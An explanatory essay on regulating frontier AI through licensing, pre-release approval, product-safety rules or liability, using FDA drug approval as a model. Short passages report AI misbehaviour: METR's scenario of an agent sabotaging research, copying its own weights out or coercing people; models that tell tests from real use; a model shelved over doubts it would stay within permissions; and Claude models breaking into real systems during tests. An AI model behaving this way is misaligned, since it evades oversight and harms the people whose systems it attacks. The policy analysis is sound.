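# Regulating Advanced AI by Licensing, Liability or Product-Safety Rules, and the Comparison with Drug Approval

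## Ways to regulate a dangerous product, and why AI raises the question

Governments regulate many products that can injure people, from medicines and aircraft to toys, and in recent years several have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models too. Governments can require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, set safety standards and police the market, or make developers pay for the harm their models cause. The best-known argument for requiring permission comes from medicine. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. Some scientists, lawyers and company heads think a powerful AI model should need similar approval.

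### From training to release

A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Because capabilities keep rising, legislators usually define the term by the amount of computation used in training. For example, California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company that trains the model is its developer. A deployer builds the model into a product or service for other people, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website.

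*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a training program runs these examples through the model and adjusts its "weights", the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. They then refine the model in post-training, partly by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones, and alternate this work with further tests until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window,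 web access and filters that block harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can later change or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

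Developers often use a model internally well before either kind of release. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, uses "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in 2026. Outside testers tend to get less time than that, while trials of a new drug usually take years. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, gathers the testing times from developers' and testers' own reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and delivered preliminary results six days before the release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

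### The harms at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects such as lost jobs. The dispute over whether AI should need approval before release is mostly about the first two.

Misuse means that a person uses a working model to cause harm. Criminals already use models for fraud and blackmail, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers use them for hacking. The most serious worry is biological and chemical weapons, because a model can give expert-level laboratory instructions to people who are not experts.

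Malfunction means the model itself fails its user, for instance by inventing facts, writing faulty code or giving bad advice. Malfunctions are riskier in AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, because a person has less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

Loss of control is the extreme case of malfunction, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how a capable agent inside the company that built it might, for example, sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade and coerce people into helping it. METR concludes that tests just before release come too late to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. It points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens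 must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys a product, and it wants the same for developers of the most powerful models.

### Four legal tools

Licensing controls who may do something. Pilots have to train, pass examinations and show that they are medically fit before flying passengers, and the aviation authority can suspend their licences if they break the rules. The authority does not examine each flight. Similarly, an official licensing AI developers would judge whether a company is fit to train or release frontier models at all.

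Approval controls a product, such as a new medicine. A drug company tests the medicine in stages, first on animals and then on growing numbers of people, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments.

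A toy maker, by contrast, doesn't need official approval before selling a particular toy. It must follow safety rules, such as those on poisonous paint or small parts that a child could choke on, and must check that the toy complies, either itself or through an outside laboratory. Lawyers call this check a conformity assessment. Inspectors can later take toys from the shelves, test them and order a recall.

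The fourth tool is liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. If a ladder breaks under a house painter, the painter can sue the manufacturer, and a court decides whether the manufacturer must pay. In some cases the painter has to show that the manufacturer was careless, and in others only that the ladder was defective.

These tools overlap. Drug approval is a strict form of product-safety regulation. Toy makers must also meet safety requirements, but they don't have to wait for an official's approval before selling. Drug approval is also a form of licensing, because the approval is a government licence for a single product. In debates about AI, "licensing" can mean licensing a company or approving a model, so it helps to check whether a proposal would have officials examine the company or the model.

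| | Licence | Approval | Standards and market policing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday example | A pilot | A new drug | A toy | A lawsuit over a broken ladder |
| When does the law act? | Before the activity begins | Before sale | Requirements apply before sale; inspections come mostly after | After harm |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The applicant | The maker | The maker must document compliance; the authority must find a fault to stop sales | Usually the injured person |
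| Who gathers the evidence? | The applicant and the examiners | The maker, in trials that the regulator reviews | The maker, then inspectors | Both sides in the lawsuit |
| Who pays for mistakes? | The public, if an unfit applicant gets through; the applicant, if the authority refuses a fit one | Patients, who may get a harmful drug or wait for a good one | People hurt before a recall; the maker, for the recall | The maker, if it loses and can pay; otherwise the victim |

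Suppose a criminal uses a new model to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down. Under a licensing law, a regulator would have examined the developer beforehand and could now suspend its licence, but the regulator might never have looked at this model. Under an approval law, the developer would have had to test the model's hacking ability, and a regulator would have decided whether the results allowed a release. Under product-safety rules like those for toys, the developer would have checked the model against a published standard and released it on its own judgement, and an authority could step in after the attack. Under liability alone, the hospital would have to sue and persuade a court that the developer should be held liable for what the criminal did.

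### What turns on the choice

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. It matters more for AI than for most products because the evidence on AI is so often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies themselves decided to release the models with extra safeguards. If a developer has to prove safety, it cannot release a model after such a result until it shows that the safeguards work. If an authority has to prove danger, the developer can release the model on the same evidence.

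Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Some models can now tell a test from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust. Who bears the burden of proof determines which kind of error a country will make more often, but no way of assigning it removes the uncertainty.

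In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017) argues for rules that apply before harm occurs over rules that respond to it. He expects lawsuits to work badly for software that learns from data, for three reasons. Courts have a workable idea of negligence for people but not for algorithms. It may be impossible to tell whether a bad decision came from a fault in the program, a fault in the data or bad luck. Responsibility is also hard to divide when one company writes the code, another sells the training data and a third adapts the result.

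These are real obstacles, but rules that apply after harm can also help prevent it, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. That reason is stronger when victims can prove their cases and the company has enough money to pay them. Rules that apply before harm can take effect at different stages. Approval at the point of sale would come too late for the dangers that METR describes, while a licence to train frontier models could take effect earlier.

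Evidence costs money, and developers must supply it to get approval. For example, one of Tutt's sample standards would require the maker of a self-driving car to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that the car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he takes from American traffic in 2012. By a standard rule of thumb, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show that. This is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a car is for and what counts as failure.

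A regulator that must approve products before release can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that does more harm than good (wrongful approval) or hold back one that would do more good than harm (wrongful delay). The victims of wrongful delay are hard to identify because they never had the product that would have helped them. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson are concerned with wrongful delay when they call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes them in its survey of the debate. The institute sees the appeal of making companies vet their systems before release, but worries that approval could become box-ticking and that the industry could come to dominate its own regulator.

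### Who has made the comparison with drugs

Tutt was an attorney in the US Department of Justice, writing in a personal capacity, when he set out the idea in a short 2016 post and then in the longer 2017 article. He proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and leave the great majority alone. It could set standards or require disclosure for others. It would require approval before sale only for certain complex and dangerous algorithms, and their developers would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures against misuse were in place. The agency could also attach conditions, for example by approving a driving program for motorways only. Tutt argues mainly from the history of the FDA, which gained its powers in steps, each after a public health disaster. He wants the agency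 for algorithms to exist before a disaster happens. His examples were programs with one job, such as driving a car, trading shares or screening job applicants. A frontier model has no single intended use, which complicates later comparisons with drug approval.

Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell took up the idea in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. Programmers usually test whether new code runs as expected and whether it disrupts the rest of the program. The three writers compare this to checking a drug for contaminants without ever testing what its active ingredients do to people.

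The comparison with drug approval came up in the US Senate in May 2023, at a hearing on AI six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy a system widely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself out of the developer's control. His plan combines a licence for the company, like a pilot's, with a test for the model, like a drug's, though it is often grouped with the calls for an "FDA for AI". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made a similar case. It discusses requiring a licence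 to deploy frontier models widely, and perhaps also to develop them. It notes that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all have such requirements, and cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made the comparison with drug approval in May 2026. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, Entrepreneur, 2026). A Chinese news report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), quotes his argument that a drug maker must convince the FDA before it sells anything, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI developers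 should face at least as much. A longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), adds that he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators where the idea came up, and that he does not expect AI development to stop. He guessed that matters would become much worse in a year or two, but said that this was speculation.

OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. The company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. Under the rule Hinton proposed, it would have had to take its evidence to a regulator before releasing the model.

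## How drug approval works

The first federal drug law in the United States, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, let companies sell medicines without testing them. The government could act only once a drug was on the market, and then only if the drug was impure or its label contained certain false statements. In a 1911 case about a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false claims about what it could cure. Congress then banned false claims of a cure, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

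Proving intent to defraud could be very hard. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, describes the case of Banbar, a supposed cure for diabetes that contained milk sugar and a plant called horsetail. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the mid-1930s, the maker showed the court letters of thanks from customers. Officials matched a sample of these letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still ruled that the maker had not intended to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until Congress changed the law in 1938.

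### Two disasters and two laws

Congress had been considering a new drug law for five years when a much larger disaster forced it to act. Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections, as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, which a few simple animal tests would have revealed. It sent out 633 shipments of the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

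Selling an untested drug was legal, so the FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it had none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. According to the FDA's own history, the stalled bill passed after the public outcry, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938.

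The new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required a company to send the FDA evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The company could then start selling unless the agency found a reason to refuse within 60 days, or 180 if it extended the period. The Act didn't say which tests a company had to run. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies often gave samples to local doctors and submitted replies such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

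The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 researchers discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened arms and legs. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, found the safety data inadequate and refused the application. But the company seeking approval had already given the drug to 1,200 American physicians, and many of their patients did not know it was experimental. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports 17 affected births in the United States.

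The safety review introduced in 1938 had kept thalidomide off the American market, but only because a reviewer objected, and the law lacked control over experimental drugs. Congress fixed that in 1962 and also required proof that new drugs work. The proof requirement grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices, where experts testified that many drugs went on sale with little sound evidence behind them. The proposals from those hearings had met years of resistance, but after thalidomide both houses of Congress passed the amendments unanimously.

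The 1962 amendments required companies to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the FDA did not object. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stayed off the market. They had to get informed consent from people in trials and report serious side effects after approval, and the FDA could for the first time require a company to withdraw a drug.

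Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which a former FDA chief counsel placed somewhere between a "scintilla" and a "preponderance" of the evidence. The proof could therefore fall short of the "more likely than not" standard that a plaintiff must meet in an ordinary lawsuit. The requirement was strict because the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, a phrase that Congress left experts to define. Under rules it issued in 1970, the FDA refused to accept uncontrolled studies as proof that a drug works. The agency also applied the new test to drugs it had let through between 1938 and 1962. With the help of thirty expert panels, it removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and drug combinations from the market.

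### From the first animal test to the trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company files an investigational new drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and information about the doctors who will run the trials. The FDA's *Step 3*, part of its guide to drug development, says that reviewers have 30 days to examine the application. They can stop the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, but they rarely do. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the plan.

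Trials on people then run in three phases. The table combines the FDA's figures for trial size and length with success rates from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which used a commercial database of nearly 11,000 development programmes from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Main purpose | People | Usual length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | 47.3% |
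| Phase II | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit in patients; plan Phase III | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Show whether the drug helps patients; look for rarer and slower side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks | None | 6 to 10 months | 91.8% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7 percent, so about one in fifteen programmes that enter Phase I ends in approval. A programme is one drug tested for one disease, so a drug tested for several diseases counts several times. The rate ranges by field from 19.1 percent for blood disorders to 4.5 percent for respiratory diseases.

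These figures are rough. The FDA puts Phase III success at only 25 to 30 percent, about half of Chancellor's figure, and does not explain how it got that number. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), an academic analysis of more than 21,000 compounds, warns that industry-curated databases may give a biased picture, and several of its results differ significantly from the widely cited ones. Failure also doesn't always mean that a drug is dangerous or useless. Companies often abandon a drug because they no longer expect it to make money.

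Most drugs that fail do so before the FDA makes its final decision. Companies know what evidence the agency expects and rarely pay to finish an application that they think will fail, so an approval rate of about 92 percent does not by itself show that the agency is lenient.

### The application and the decision

If the trials go well, the company submits a new drug application. The application must include the proposed label and reports of all the company's studies of the drug, favorable or not, from animal tests to Phase III. In its guidance, the FDA asks for two large controlled trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one if other evidence confirms the result.

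Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists each review their own part of the application. As the FDA's *Step 4* describes, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. Others inspect the factory, because a change in manufacturing can alter the drug's chemistry, and the company has to show that it will sell the same product it tested. (The FDA has separate rules for medical software that changes after approval.) Difficult cases may go to a committee of outside experts, whose advice the agency usually follows but does not have to. A senior official then makes the decision.

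The FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. A medicine that damages the nerves might be acceptable for a deadly cancer but not for mild headaches. The agency therefore approves a drug for a stated use in a stated group of patients. It works out the label with the company, including the doses and warnings. The company may advertise the drug only for approved uses, though doctors can legally prescribe it for others.

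If the evidence falls short, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" that explains why. The company can then run more studies, correct the faults, ask for a hearing or give up.

The FDA also has a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases lacking good treatments. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is likely to predict a benefit but is not itself the benefit. For example, the FDA approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec because three Phase II studies showed that it greatly reduced the number of cancerous cells in patients' blood and bone marrow. The company must keep studying the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if later studies do not confirm the early results.

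### Years of trials, months of review

The trials in the table take about two to seven years in total. Gaps between phases often make the whole course longer, and Chancellor treats ten years as typical. The FDA's review is much shorter, usually eight months to a year. The agency has 60 days to check that an application is complete and then 6 to 10 months to decide.

That wait used to be longer, averaging 21 to 29 months before 1992, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). That year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, in return for deadlines for its decisions. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, approvals have also risen, from an average of 25 new drugs a year in the first decade of this century to about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, with 46 in 2025.

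Faster paperwork could therefore save months at most. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of this kind of regulation is the experiments that come before the decision. But the regulator is partly responsible for that burden too, because companies plan their trials around what it will accept. Economists who estimate the lives lost to slow approval need to count the time spent on trials as well as the time spent on review.

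### Why trials need a control group

Suppose 100 people with an infection take a new drug and 60 of them recover within a week. This is weak evidence that the drug works, because many of them might have recovered anyway. Researchers also need to know how many similar people would recover within a week without the drug.

They could compare the 60 with patients whose doctors chose not to use the drug, but those patients may differ in other ways. Doctors tend to pick healthier patients for experimental treatments, so the treated group may do better even if the drug is useless. The researchers can adjust for age or weight, but not for differences nobody has measured.

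Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, neither the doctors' judgement nor the patients' health can influence the choice. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. Suppose 60 of 100 people recover with the drug and 40 of 100 without it. If the drug did nothing, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred, so the drug is probably responsible. Researchers often give the control group a placebo, an inactive look-alike, and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who has which. Otherwise, expectations could affect how patients feel or how doctors judge their progress.

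A shortage of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, helped to establish the randomized trial. Shortly after the Second World War, Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone with tuberculosis, which gave the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues a good reason to choose at random who received it. Their results, published in 1948, showed that the drug worked. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and could treat more of their patients, but Junod notes that their data were less conclusive.

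### The harms that trials miss

A trial is much better at showing a common benefit than at ruling out a rare harm. Imagine that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of the people who take it. The chance that none of *n* patients in a trial suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians look for the *p* that would make this result only 5 percent likely:

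(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients suffers a harm, the upper 95 percent bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

So even if 3,000 people take a drug in Phase III and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later took the drug, that rate would mean 10,000 cases. The real bound is often weaker, because *n* includes only the people who took the drug. If half of the 3,000 received a placebo, the bound rises to 1 in 500. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to give the drug to 30,000 people. (The same rule lies behind the 265 million miles that a self-driving fleet would need to drive under Tutt's sample standard.)

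The rule also assumes that a harm would show up during the trial and that somebody would recognise it. These assumptions can fail when a drug makes a common illness more common, as Merck's painkiller Vioxx did. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 people took it without any apparent increase in heart attacks or strokes. A year later, results came out from VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with arthritis. In the Vioxx group, 0.4 percent had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent in the naproxen group. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, which was the explanation Merck favoured.

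The APPROVe trial, designed to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, settled the matter. Researchers gave Vioxx to 1,287 people and a placebo to 1,299. Of these, 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on the placebo, a difference that became clear only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it, and later paid 4.85 billion dollars to settle most of the resulting lawsuits.

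Reports from individual doctors could hardly have settled this question. Older people often have heart attacks, so a doctor cannot tell whether a painkiller caused a particular one. Such reports work better for harms that are otherwise very rare, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide. To tell whether a drug causes a common illness, researchers need a comparison group and enough time, even after the drug has gone on sale.

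### How a veto produces evidence

A company that can sell a drug without a good trial has little reason to run one, because the trial costs money and may show that the drug does not work. At Kefauver's hearings, the industry defended its prices by saying that research was expensive and most products failed. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that failure was part of research, but said the trouble was that companies "market so many of their failures".

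A veto changes this calculation, because a company can't sell its drug without a trial. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more than they otherwise would, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because a regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would demand of itself. Companies also have a longer-term reason to cooperate. They earn most from their newest drugs, so even a company with a successful drug on the market will soon need the regulator's approval again.

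The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes producing this information as one of the main benefits of drug approval. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The results remain useful after the approval decision. For example, they help determine the drug's label, which doctors use when they prescribe.

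The history mostly supports this argument. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the studies behind the older drugs "inadequate beyond belief" and said that trials improved after the agency enforced the 1962 standard. Statistics and medical research were also advancing at the time, so the veto was not the only cause. But companies could have used properly controlled trials earlier, and most did not until the law required it. Hill had published his streptomycin trial 14 years before the amendments, yet the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna said at Kefauver's hearings that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were still "almost impossible to find".

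The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will carry out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Moore and Furberg, who followed up 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another 8 studies for the agency to review, leaving 51, or 60 percent, outstanding. Some of these may have needed more than five years, so the figure does not show that the companies broke their promises. But companies have less financial reason to hurry these studies than a Phase III trial, because a delay does not stop them from selling the drug.

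Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still require new warnings or take it off the market, but the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's ability to act drops significantly. Withdrawing a drug means taking it away from patients who already use it, and an unfinished study gives the FDA little evidence to justify doing so.

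## Where AI models differ from drugs as things to approve

The FDA's veto produces good evidence partly because of what drugs are and how companies make them. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help this kind of regulation work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it. Scientists know roughly which harms to look for and how to measure them. Outsiders can tell whether a company is developing a drug or testing it. The industry is also small and orderly enough to police, with help from doctors, insurers and other institutions.

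Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all these conditions yet, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. For drugs, laws and professions created several of these conditions over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, and later events bear on several of their doubts.

### Few developers and large training runs

A company with a promising drug cannot stay hidden for long. It needs a patent on the molecule to make money, and it needs hospitals and doctors to run its trials. The FDA also deals with one "sponsor" for each drug, the firm that prepares and submits the application, even if another firm discovered the molecule.

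The developers of frontier models are easy to find too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier models much as aviation officials certify aircraft, cites the small number of models as one reason approval could work. Only companies that can invest heavily can train models with dangerous capabilities. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this could change if training becomes cheaper, and that smaller developers would have less money to spend on compliance.

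Deployers are a harder problem because they may change a model's safeguards or connect it to new software, whereas a pharmacist hands over a pill as the factory made it. Deployers also often lack the inside information needed to test the result properly. A regulator could borrow the sponsor rule from drug approval and make one company responsible for each model, including the changes it lets customers make. That could work while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, but it would not work for open-weight models.

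Selling a drug in secret is also difficult, because patients want their insurance to pay, and insurers pay for listed products from licensed providers. An AI company can sell directly through a website. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a January 2024 memo on a discussion among experts on drugs and AI, finds no comparable check between AI companies and their market. It also notes that doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they think does not help, which gives patients some protection when the FDA makes a mistake. AI users have little protection of this kind.

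A large training run, however, is hard to hide. It uses so many chips and so much electricity that the companies supplying the computing power could notice and report it. Such reporting would miss cheaper work on an existing model, and would help little if the data centre were in a country that did not cooperate.

A country with weak drug laws mainly endangers its own patients, but people anywhere can use an AI model over the internet. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules are far more important for AI than for drugs, and note that countries with lighter rules might attract developers. They also point out that Europe's drug standards were once weaker than American ones but later moved towards them. That is only mildly reassuring, because European governments were protecting their own patients. A country that hosts an AI developer could gain jobs and tax revenue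 while people elsewhere suffer much of the harm.

AI models resemble drugs in two more ways. Frontier developers follow a fairly standard sequence, from planning through training and testing to release, so a regulator could step in between stages, as it does between the phases of a drug trial. Developers also know far more about their models than any government does. *Certified Safe* argues that requiring approval would narrow this gap, because companies would have to reveal what they know to get permission. This disclosure was one of the main benefits of the veto over drugs, and it would be no less valuable for AI.

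### When a changed model is a new product

A pharmacy sells the same molecule that was tested in the trial, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients and apply them to the next one. Copies of an AI model are as uniform as pills until someone alters them, but people alter them all the time. Developers update them. Customers "fine-tune" them, training them further on a small set of examples for a particular job. Programmers add "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Any of these changes can make a model more dangerous, at a small fraction of the cost of training it.

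Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot with filters that block requests for help with hacking. The developer copies the model to a second data centre. Its behaviour stays the same, so new tests would be pointless, but there is now another copy to guard. The developer then trains the model a little more to make its answers more polite. This is probably harmless, but further training can alter a model in ways nobody intended. Next, a customer gives the model a web browser and lets it work unsupervised overnight. The weights are unchanged, yet a model that could only describe an attack may now be able to carry one out. Finally, someone removes the filters. The weights are still the same, but the regulator approved the model with the filters in place.

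A rule based on training computation would probably miss all four changes. It could also require approval for a model almost identical to the last one, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether such a model should count as new. Requiring approval for every change would be worse, because it would delay fixes for security flaws. A more sensible rule would treat a model as new when a change might increase a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard the approval depended on.

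That rule also has drawbacks. Often, only a test can show whether a change has increased a dangerous ability, so the developer would have to run quick checks to find out whether it needed to run full ones. The regulator would have to trust the developer with many small decisions. The regulator would also have to work out how far a fault in one version applies to the others, whereas everyone who reports a side effect of a drug has taken the same molecule.

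### Seeing the tests

A company can hardly run a large drug trial in secret, because the FDA, hospitals, ethics committees and outside statisticians know about it. Some companies still fail to report important trials, but the regulator knows the trials took place.

AI developers run most of their tests on their own computers. A company could test a model many times and report only the best result, or leave some tests undocumented. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with the much closer oversight of banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter.

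Developers do not always know what happened in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. In August it found the fourth, from January, in transcripts it had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

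A regulator could hardly have noticed something that the developer overlooked for seven months. But the search also points to an advantage of AI tests over drug trials. Developers can record everything a model does in a test, and an inspector could review the records later. No hospital has such a complete record of what a drug did inside a patient. Outsiders cannot see AI tests mainly because they have no right to the records, and a law could give them that right.

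### Harms that nobody can list in advance

Doctors know where to look for a new drug's harms, even though in theory it could do almost anything to the body. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to detect liver damage. They have seen this damage many times, so they can work out how likely it is to lead to a transplant or death.

Some harms from AI are easy to name but their probability is hard to estimate, such as the risk that a particular model will help someone make a biological weapon. There may be other harms that nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because their designers had not imagined one.

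A clinical trial is also a poor way to measure misuse, because misuse depends on who the users are. Suppose one user in ten million would use a model to attempt a mass attack. If a billion people used the model, about a hundred would attempt one, but a trial with 3,000 randomly chosen users would have only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of including such a user. Developers therefore ask testers to play the attacker, which can show what attackers could do with a model but not how often people would try.

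Defenders of approval can reply that the FDA didn't start with a complete list of harms either. A regulator could begin with a few serious and well-defined dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and add others as it learned. Drug regulation grew roughly this way, but the lessons came from disasters. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI might be very hard to recover from. They also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can imagine a catastrophe.

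### Benefits without a named disease

The FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits because it knows what the drug is for. A general-purpose model has no single use. One that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its computers or help a criminal break into them. It can also write letters and explain algebra, and there is no obvious way to add up these benefits and weigh them against the risk of an attack.

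AI Now's memo says there is no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI, and treats this as a reason to regulate. It argues that developers should have to explain which problems their systems address and what good they do for society, instead of only reporting where they fail. The memo finds approval best suited to particular applications. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays, for example, has a clear job, and researchers can compare it with radiologists. For the general model underneath such applications, the memo warns that listing every possible harm in advance may be intractable. It suggests that how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system might be a better guide.

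Approving only the applications would leave a large gap, though, because a criminal who wants help with hacking could use the general model directly.

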